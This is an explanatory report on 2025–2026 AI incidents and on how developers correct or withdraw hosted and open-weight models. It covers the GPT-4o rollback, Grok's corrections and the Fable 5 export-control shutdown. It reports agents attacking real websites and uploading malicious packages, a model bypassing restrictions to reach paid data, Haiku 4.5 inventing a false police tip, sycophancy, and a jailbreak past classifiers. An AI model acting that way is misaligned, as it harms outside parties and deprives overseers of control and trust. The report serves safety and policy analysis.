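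Anthropic had similar trouble in tests built by an outside partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported. Two of the affected companies did not notice anything until Anthropic told them.

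A model that attacks a target it has been told is fake is easier to excuse than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, some of which noted in their reasoning that they were probably not authorised. Anthropic nevertheless blamed the models' willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task, as well as a configuration mistake. The company paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that detects an attempt to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

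### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In October, Anthropic reported an incident that involved no hacking. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses and developers, to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, with a form for sending tips to the police. Although the page didn't describe a suspect, the model wrote in the form that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, and submitted it.

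Anthropic's instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not forbid it to submit forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains. A careful person would still have known not to submit a false witness statement, so the gap in the instructions only partly explains the failure.

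The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and published its report on 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The report also described Claude models exploiting flaws in outside servers and bypassing restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

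### Release status or exposure?

The table sets five of these cases side by side. "Noticed" means that the organisation running the agent had detected the activity.

| Case (2026) | Release status | Outsiders affected | Time until noticed | From noticing to telling | What stopped or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian systems, June | Internal agent | Four government systems | 55 days | 29 days, to the agency | Government taskforce and review |
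| Hugging Face, July | Mainly an internal model; also Sol, on sale | Hugging Face; accounts on four other services | 8 days | 1 day, to Hugging Face; 2 days, to the public | Internal model shut down; test blocked; training paused |
| False police tip, July | On sale | Philadelphia police | 72 days | 11 days, to the public | Live internet access off in Anthropic's internal evaluations |
| AISI's test, July | Mythos 5 with selected partners; Sol on sale | A software project and GitHub users | 3 days | 7 days, to the public | Runs ended; tighter network controls |
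| Contact with a chatbot, September | Internal model in training | A public chatbot service | 15 minutes | 5 days, to the public | Run ended; training paused |

Delays in noticing incidents were not linked to whether the model had been released. The two longest involved an internal agent in Australia and a commercially available model in Philadelphia, and in both cases nobody was watching the agent closely enough to notice at the time. Live monitoring made the biggest difference to how quickly incidents were noticed. Once an organisation knew about an incident, it took between a day and a month to tell someone outside, and the longest wait was in a case that only OpenAI knew about.

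Release status had more influence on what happened to the models. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI shut down the internal model but kept selling Sol. That could be a double standard, since closing a research prototype disappoints no customers. But OpenAI may also have treated them differently because the internal model did most of the damage and the version of Sol that customers use has safeguards that the test copies lacked. If OpenAI's hundredfold estimate is roughly right, withdrawing Sol would have removed a much smaller risk than shutting down the tests did.

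Most of the changes reduced exposure, which depends on how much an agent can reach and how well someone is watching it. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym for every model, including the one on sale. AISI tightened its network controls for future tests. Reducing exposure was the right first step for incidents that began in a test.

The risk of an incident continues after release. On 29 September, four days after pausing internal work in which its latest models used tools, OpenAI launched its always-on GPT-6 Astra agents for customers. Astra was older than the models in training, and its agents had safeguards and monitoring that a model in training might lack. The two decisions can therefore be consistent, but only if the safeguards work as well for customers as OpenAI expects.

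The Philadelphia case is harder to explain this way. A classifier that looks for cyberattacks would probably not block a short, polite message in a web form, so the customer version of Haiku 4.5 might well have sent the same tip. Anthropic cut its own evaluations off from the live internet, while customers could still use the model. Few customers ask a model to invent things to do on random web pages, and one false tip doesn't show how often Haiku would make up information in ordinary work. Anthropic would need to measure that rate in the version customers use to know whether the product needed correcting as well as the test.

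## How can a developer correct a model it still hosts?

If Anthropic found that Haiku 4.5 often makes things up in ordinary work, it could change the model without asking customers to install anything. A deployment correction is any change a developer makes to a released model or to people's access to it, from a new sentence in the model's instructions to a full shutdown.

### The toolkit

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed that companies prepare these changes in advance. At the time, most public work on dangerous models dealt with tests before launch. O'Brien and colleagues expected those tests to miss some dangers and others to appear later, when users found ways to make a model more capable. They took many of the tools from earlier research and the procedure from a US government guide to computer security incidents. They added a plan for a company whose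 dangerous model already has customers.

Their catalogue has five groups of corrections. A developer can restrict users, by blocking certain accounts or serving only an approved list. It can limit how often people use the model, for example by capping requests per hour. It can restrict features, for example by filtering dangerous answers or training the model not to give them. It can restrict uses, by banning high-stakes work or cutting the model off from other software. It can also shut the model down or, in the extreme case, destroy it. Developers can combine these corrections, for instance by capping requests for everyone except emergency services.

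The response has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. For the payment model, the developer would prepare by deciding before launch how many early payments justify action, who can order it at night, and what customers will use in the meantime. During monitoring, it counts early payments and investigates alarms. In execution, it first contains the problem, for example by cutting the model's connection to the bank, and warns customers and the authorities. It then works on the cause. In recovery, it tests the repaired model, ideally with outsiders, restores service and works out why its original tests missed the problem.

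Some corrections can be automatic. In one hypothetical case, the system cuts off most customers once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, and the head of the security team then shuts the model down without first contacting the chief executive. But a trigger that is too sensitive takes a working product away unnecessarily, and staff who see many false alarms start to ignore alarms. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown.

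Companies now use several of these tools. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 lists two levels of access to its cybersecurity models for approved defenders, which is in practice an approved list. Anthropic's partner programme for Mythos is another. Fable 5 has a fallback, a weaker model that handles blocked requests. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is a trigger set in advance, though the company made it for its own tests and training.

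### How the corrections differ

A developer can change the system prompt, the standing instructions it adds to every conversation before the user's first message. This is one of the quickest corrections, though the catalogue does not list it. The table compares it with the other main tools. The times are rough estimates, except for the rollback time, which comes from a 2025 case.

| Correction | How fast it acts | What it can miss | Who bears the cost |
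|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking accounts | Minutes, once the developer knows whom to block | People who open new accounts or use the model through another company's app | Blocked users, including innocent ones |
| Limiting requests | Minutes to hours | Harm that takes only one answer | Heavy users |
| Changing the system prompt | Hours | Tendencies in the weights that the new instructions don't overcome | All users, if the new wording makes other answers worse |
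| Adding a classifier | Hours to adjust an existing one, often weeks to build one | Requests unlike its training examples | People whose legitimate requests look dangerous |
| Rollback | About a day | Faults that the older version shares | Users who lose the update's improvements |
| Retraining | Weeks or months | Situations unlike the training exercises | The developer, and users who live with the fault until it is ready |
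| Shutdown | Minutes for one service, longer to find every copy | Harm already done | Everyone who depends on the model |

A developer can correct a hosted model quickly by changing its system prompt, because the weights stay the same. But a hurried change can cause a new problem. Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds.

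A classifier is more selective, but even a good one makes many mistakes when it screens a large number of payments. The payment model makes 15,000 early payments in a million, and a classifier that caught 95% of them would miss 750. If it also wrongly stopped 1% of the proper payments, it would hold up 9,850, about two in five of all the payments it stopped. The developer could loosen the classifier to stop fewer proper payments, but more early payments would get through. Anthropic turned to a new classifier when the US government had Fable 5 withdrawn in 2026.

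O'Brien and colleagues warn that retraining a model on people's ratings steers it away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. Retraining is also slow, partly because the developer must check that it has not caused new faults. In an emergency, a developer would normally use a faster tool first and then retrain the model.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI corrected a model it hosted in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

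OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

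The update had passed OpenAI's checks. Automated test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honest advice. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that was too agreeable with ordinary users.

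OpenAI trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then judged the user trial partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well in that trial whether or not its answers were good for them.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour such as deception as a reason to block a launch, even without a precise measurement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and announce small updates. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly over deception, is consistent with the first promise.

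The rollback was fairly easy for OpenAI because the previous version was still available and hardly anyone could have built a product around a four-day-old update. But a rollback also brings back the old version's faults. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 more than three months later, it said the new model was less sycophantic, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, so the version it restored in April evidently still had room for improvement.

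### Two corrections to Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply publicly to posts on Musk's social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update restored some outdated instructions. The next day Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes without being prompted on the subject. According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company noticed the problem that morning, but the update stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI paused the replies.

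xAI also began deleting the posts and said it had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok could publish it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). To find the cause, the company tested Grok's instructions piece by piece. It blamed three passages, including one that told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people and another that told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. The company removed the outdated code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

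Pausing the replies stopped the public harm at once, and few people would have depended on Grok's comments for their work. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders check the instructions, but they still can't tell whether the model would behave badly under different ones. xAI explained why the posts appeared that day, but not how readily the underlying model produces such material.

The problem with sexualised images lasted much longer. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported on 2 January that xAI had said nothing for days about a 28 December image of two girls. Grok had generated a widely shared apology at a user's request. At the peak in January, people used Grok to alter photographs this way thousands of times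 an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) noted that a first, limited restriction came in the second week of January. On 14 January, 17 days after the image of the two girls, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account on the network from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. DW reported that xAI had also limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers to deter anonymous abuse. All free users lost these features, but an abuser could still get them by subscribing.

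Reuters reporters tested the result by giving the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that the chatbot produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January (82%) and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month (67%). The drop could be due to chance, and xAI did not say whether it had changed anything in between. However, Grok's public account no longer produced such images in the same large numbers.

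X had corrected one route to the model but left another open. A hosted model often has several routes, such as a social network account, a separate app and a service for software developers. A filter on one does not protect the others. The reporters also put the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused every time, so xAI's rivals already had safeguards that worked on these prompts. The reporters did not test requests for full nudity or explicit sex.

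Other evidence from that year suggests that the corrections were incomplete. Desmarais (2026) reported that a think tank had analysed material users made with Grok in mid-January and found that the overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that the British MP Jess Asato had asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok.

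During an investigation, Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, found that some X users could reach pornography without proving their age. X then made a further change to its systems to block pornography for those users, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This change restricted which users could see the material but did nothing for the people in the pictures.

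xAI may have been short of people to prepare for any of this. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. Vergnolle also found that X's three annual reports on the risks of its services never assessed Grok. If that is right, the weakness was in the first of O'Brien and colleagues' four stages, well before anyone had to choose a correction.

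### Why shutdown becomes more expensive

A developer could have ended either problem by switching the whole model off. Microsoft had already shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic posts, and Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues noted that neither had been available long enough for other products to depend on it. They worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once many products relied on it.

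One reason is that retiring a model breaks software that many companies have built to use it. Requests to a retired model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. A replacement may answer differently or accept less text at once, so customers need time to test it. Customers who have fine-tuned a model lose more. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will switch off GPT-4o on its service for software developers, along with every version that customers have fine-tuned from it. Eight days earlier, it will stop its remaining customers from starting new fine-tuning through its self-service system, so they can't train a replacement there afterwards.

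A shutdown is harder to coordinate when a model is also sold through cloud companies. Anthropic warns that its models can have different retirement dates on different clouds, even on platforms it operates itself. The day after GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, a customer of Microsoft's cloud asked on a help forum whether a smaller version would be retired there too, wanting to switch before a live product went down (Patel, 2026, *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*). That retirement was planned, but in an emergency the developer may need its partners to act within hours. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that oblige any partner holding the weights to carry out a correction.

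Users can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some people complained about broken routines at work and others about losing a source of comfort. One user quoted by Platformer wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring the model back and that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people relied on.

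This attachment may partly result from the fault that OpenAI had tried to correct in April, since people tend to like a model that agrees with them. VentureBeat reported one view that the campaign to save GPT-4o was itself evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. But some complaints came from people who used the model for creative work and needed time to change their methods. A developer that treated every objection as a sign of unhealthy dependence would overlook these users.

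On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o a second time, and it removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models had gained some of the warmth people missed. Based on the 700 million weekly users that Platformer reported in August 2025, 0.1% would be 700,000 people, although fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of them tried to build their own versions.

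The second attempt succeeded partly because OpenAI gave two weeks' notice, offered replacements and left the model available to software developers. Business customers could keep using it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Most people had already moved to newer models, which also helped.

### Notice periods and fallback models

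Longer notice reduces the disruption further. OpenAI now promises software developers at least six months for models on general release, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Despite its policy, OpenAI announced the January 2027 shutdown of GPT-4o only three months in advance and gave no reason for the shorter notice.

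A notice period is little use when a model is dangerous, because the danger continues while customers prepare. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster when safety or legal compliance requires it. After the GPT-5 launch, Platformer argued for a similar rule that would require several months' notice unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended that developers put the right to make corrections in their contracts, so that a promise of continuous service doesn't push them to restore a dangerous model.

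Fallback models are more useful in an emergency. A hospital or power company could agree in advance to switch to an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and practise doing so. This works only if the fallback doesn't have the same fault. In the invented case with the 3% trigger, the company won't bring back any earlier model until it has checked whether those models could behave the same way. O'Brien and colleagues accept that some customers will neglect their backup systems whatever their contracts require.

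A shutdown doesn't have to be permanent. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can bring old models back. It could therefore shut a model down on incomplete evidence and restore it if the concern turned out to be unfounded. Customers would still lose the service in the meantime, and some might move to a competitor that had taken no precautions.

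## What happened when the US government had a released model withdrawn?

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models three days after launching them because the US Commerce Department had imposed export controls on both. It brought them back less than three weeks later. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model.

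### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy also told Bessent he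 was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the models. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take them down because of a "national security threat", but provided no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

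### Why everyone lost access

Under the "deemed export" rule in US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The letter therefore covered an engineer working in California on a visa as well as a customer in France, and it also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The rule exempts US permanent residents.

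The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka says the shutdown could have been much narrower if the company had collected this information. But Greenberg Traurig notes that many businesses build a model into their own tools, so their foreign employees may use it indirectly. Anthropic would therefore also have needed to know the nationality of its customers' staff. A narrower shutdown would still have cut off every foreign user abroad. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5.

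Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model off the market for everyone and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. Officials had earlier asked Anthropic by phone to take the models down altogether, which supports this reading.

### The government's reasons

Since the letter gave no reasons, the government's case comes mostly from social media posts and anonymous briefings. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had previously led its AI policy, gave the fullest account on 13 June. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then imposed the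 controls "reluctantly" and hoped to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that Sacks rejected the company's description of the flaw as minor, arguing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious.

Another source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, and said the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Anthropic had also spent two months warning that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

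Sacks's account and Anthropic's conflict less than they first appear to. Anthropic did argue with the finding instead of acting on it, telling officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. But it could not have built and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so withdrawing the model was the only practical way to meet the demand to fix or withdraw it by mid-afternoon.

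Nolan also relays a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a group linked to China of having already used the jailbreak. That would have made it a security incident as well as a research finding, but the government published no evidence, and Anthropic said officials never raised the matter in talks about the jailbreak. Trust between the government and Anthropic had also suffered over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the added organisations, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have given some officials an opportunity to do what they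 already wanted.

Critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by naming the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the export controls, but the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the controls. The public evidence doesn't settle what motivated the order, though it is more informative about whether the jailbreak justified one.

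### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic expected people to find some jailbreaks, so it set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that resemble dangerous ones but are probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" wider than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets an answer only to a request within the margin, while a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies Amazon's discovery as minor.

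To support this, Anthropic checked whether weaker models could produce the same results. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit only one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write an equivalent demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and sits on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request before the order came. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the code Amazon used contained flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted, and that the researchers had to do part of the work by hand. She considered the model's answers normal help for people defending software. Repairing a flaw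 and attacking it both start with finding it, so a model that can't help find flaws is less useful to defenders.

Many security professionals agreed. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but said they were "not uniquely good". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* noted that OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar help finding and repairing flaws, faced no restriction. Most of the signatories had not read the Amazon report, so their letter is better evidence about what other models could do than about the jailbreak.

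The comparison with weaker models shows that these particular answers gave an attacker little new help, but it is less informative about the safeguards. Amazon's researchers used flaws simple enough for Haiku to exploit at least one of them, so their test could not show whether the same approach would get more help from Fable 5 on a difficult target. Officials had good reason to ask that question on 12 June, when nobody outside Anthropic could have answered it with confidence.

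The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined Fable 5's original safeguards and the later ones. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers judged both "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department that restricted the model for 18 days had experts who thought well of its original safeguards.

### Was the response proportionate?

Stopping the models was easy, and Anthropic did it less than five hours after receiving the letter. The models had been public for only three days, Opus 4.8 was available as a fallback, and Anthropic could restore them later. Under those conditions, pausing them for a few days to find out how far the jailbreak went would have been reasonable, even if it probably didn't go far.

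A shutdown of almost three weeks is harder to defend, because Anthropic had published its main evidence on the first night and the government never published any to rebut it. *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement, in which Anthropic objected to "recalling" a commercial model over a narrow potential jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop all frontier model launches, because every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses. That argument is sound if the standard was that no jailbreak may exist, but weaker if, as one official told Axios, the standard was stricter only for models with the abilities of Mythos.

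The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Approved partners already had that model with some of its safeguards lifted, so they gained nothing from a way around Fable's safeguards. The government's doubts about who those partners were could explain it, but those doubts had little to do with Amazon's finding, and the right remedy was a shorter list of partners.

Officials also seem to have had two aims. Sacks said the controls could end once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. An official quoted by Transformer said the model had to stay locked, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. A better classifier would achieve only the first aim. In a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to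 lift the restriction and whether the department had judged other models by the same standard.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Transformer also said that some models probably need official approval, but it called the withdrawal order arbitrary because it was not based on formal tests or an agreed threshold and disrupted customers who already had the model.

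### The new classifier and its cost

Access returned in steps. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 became available worldwide again.

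In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a classifier to detect the technique in the Amazon report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says any answers that still get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure applies only to one known technique, and it describes single attempts, though an attacker can make many. If the classifier missed exactly 1% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The true chance could be much lower, because repeated attempts resemble one another and Anthropic's monitoring might notice them.

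Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not publish a rate. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that defenders spend much of their day on ordinary coding and debugging, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the restored model more restricted on coding and basic biology questions, though these complaints don't show how common the problem was.

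Before the controls ended, Moussouris predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. The 99% figure counts against the first prediction, and Anthropic's admission supports the second.

The change may have done little for security. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. An attacker therefore loses little in the cases in Amazon's report. The classifier helps only if the technique would also have worked on harder problems, where Fable 5 is better than Opus, and nobody has published evidence that it would.

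### What Anthropic promised

In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reported that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not keep its word.

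Anthropic set out its commitments in more detail:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give chosen government bodies early access to both the model and its safeguards, so that they can test them before a broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside the testers.
- When it learns of a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the government and share any new safeguards for independent testing. The government will also see its reports on malicious users before publication.
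- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for official tests.
- It will work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry, including a shared scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

The promise to share information quickly addresses a problem from June, when senior officials heard about the jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive. Early access is less clearly a solution. Anthropic says the US government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and those tests did not prevent the dispute. The two sides had not agreed on which test results should stop a release or which later discoveries should lead to a model's withdrawal, and the commitments don't set a threshold for either.

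The government acted earlier with the next major model. At its request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners in late June and delayed the public launch until July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite optimal. But the restriction was much less disruptive than the one on Fable 5, because no member of the public lost a service they were already using.

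### Was the order lawful?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of its product reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

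The main legal difficulty is that using a hosted model may not be an export, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

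The government could reply that foreign rivals can copy some of the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply is weak. The deemed export rule excludes compiled software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing a compiled program an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make giving access to a chatbot an export.

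Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the order more plausible because some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone develop tools for cyberattacks. But this theory would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, so the legal question would depend on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak.

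The order's reach was another problem. The second power concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement applied to foreign nationals from every country, including close allies. Mayer Brown called this unprecedented but accepted that the model's reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that an executive order signed ten days earlier had explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing of frontier models.

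No court ruled on whether the government's letter was valid. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government could therefore send another such letter, and the developer that received it would still not know whether it was valid.

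### The same order against an open-weight model

If Anthropic had published the model's weights on 9 June, people around the world would have had three days to copy them before the letter arrived. The order could have made Anthropic stop supplying the files, and it might have led American companies to stop running the model for others. But it could not have recalled the copies people already had.

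People running their own copies of the model could have left out both the original classifiers and the new one, so they would not have needed Amazon's jailbreak. The important finding would have been the model's underlying hacking ability, which Anthropic knew about before launch.

The law might also have been less help against an open-weight model. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export controls, since they are the technology itself. However, the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, according to Harvard Law Review, and a developer could argue that this covers published weights. Many open-weight models also come from foreign companies, and the department can't so easily send them a binding letter. To have anything like the effect it had on Fable 5, the department would have had to act against an American developer before the weights went online.

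## What can be fixed once the weights have been downloaded?

A developer that discovers a fault in weights it has published can release a corrected version, take down the old files and warn users, but none of these steps changes the copies people already have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* illustrates this with two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI could reverse the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, but it could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

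### Why weights don't update like an app

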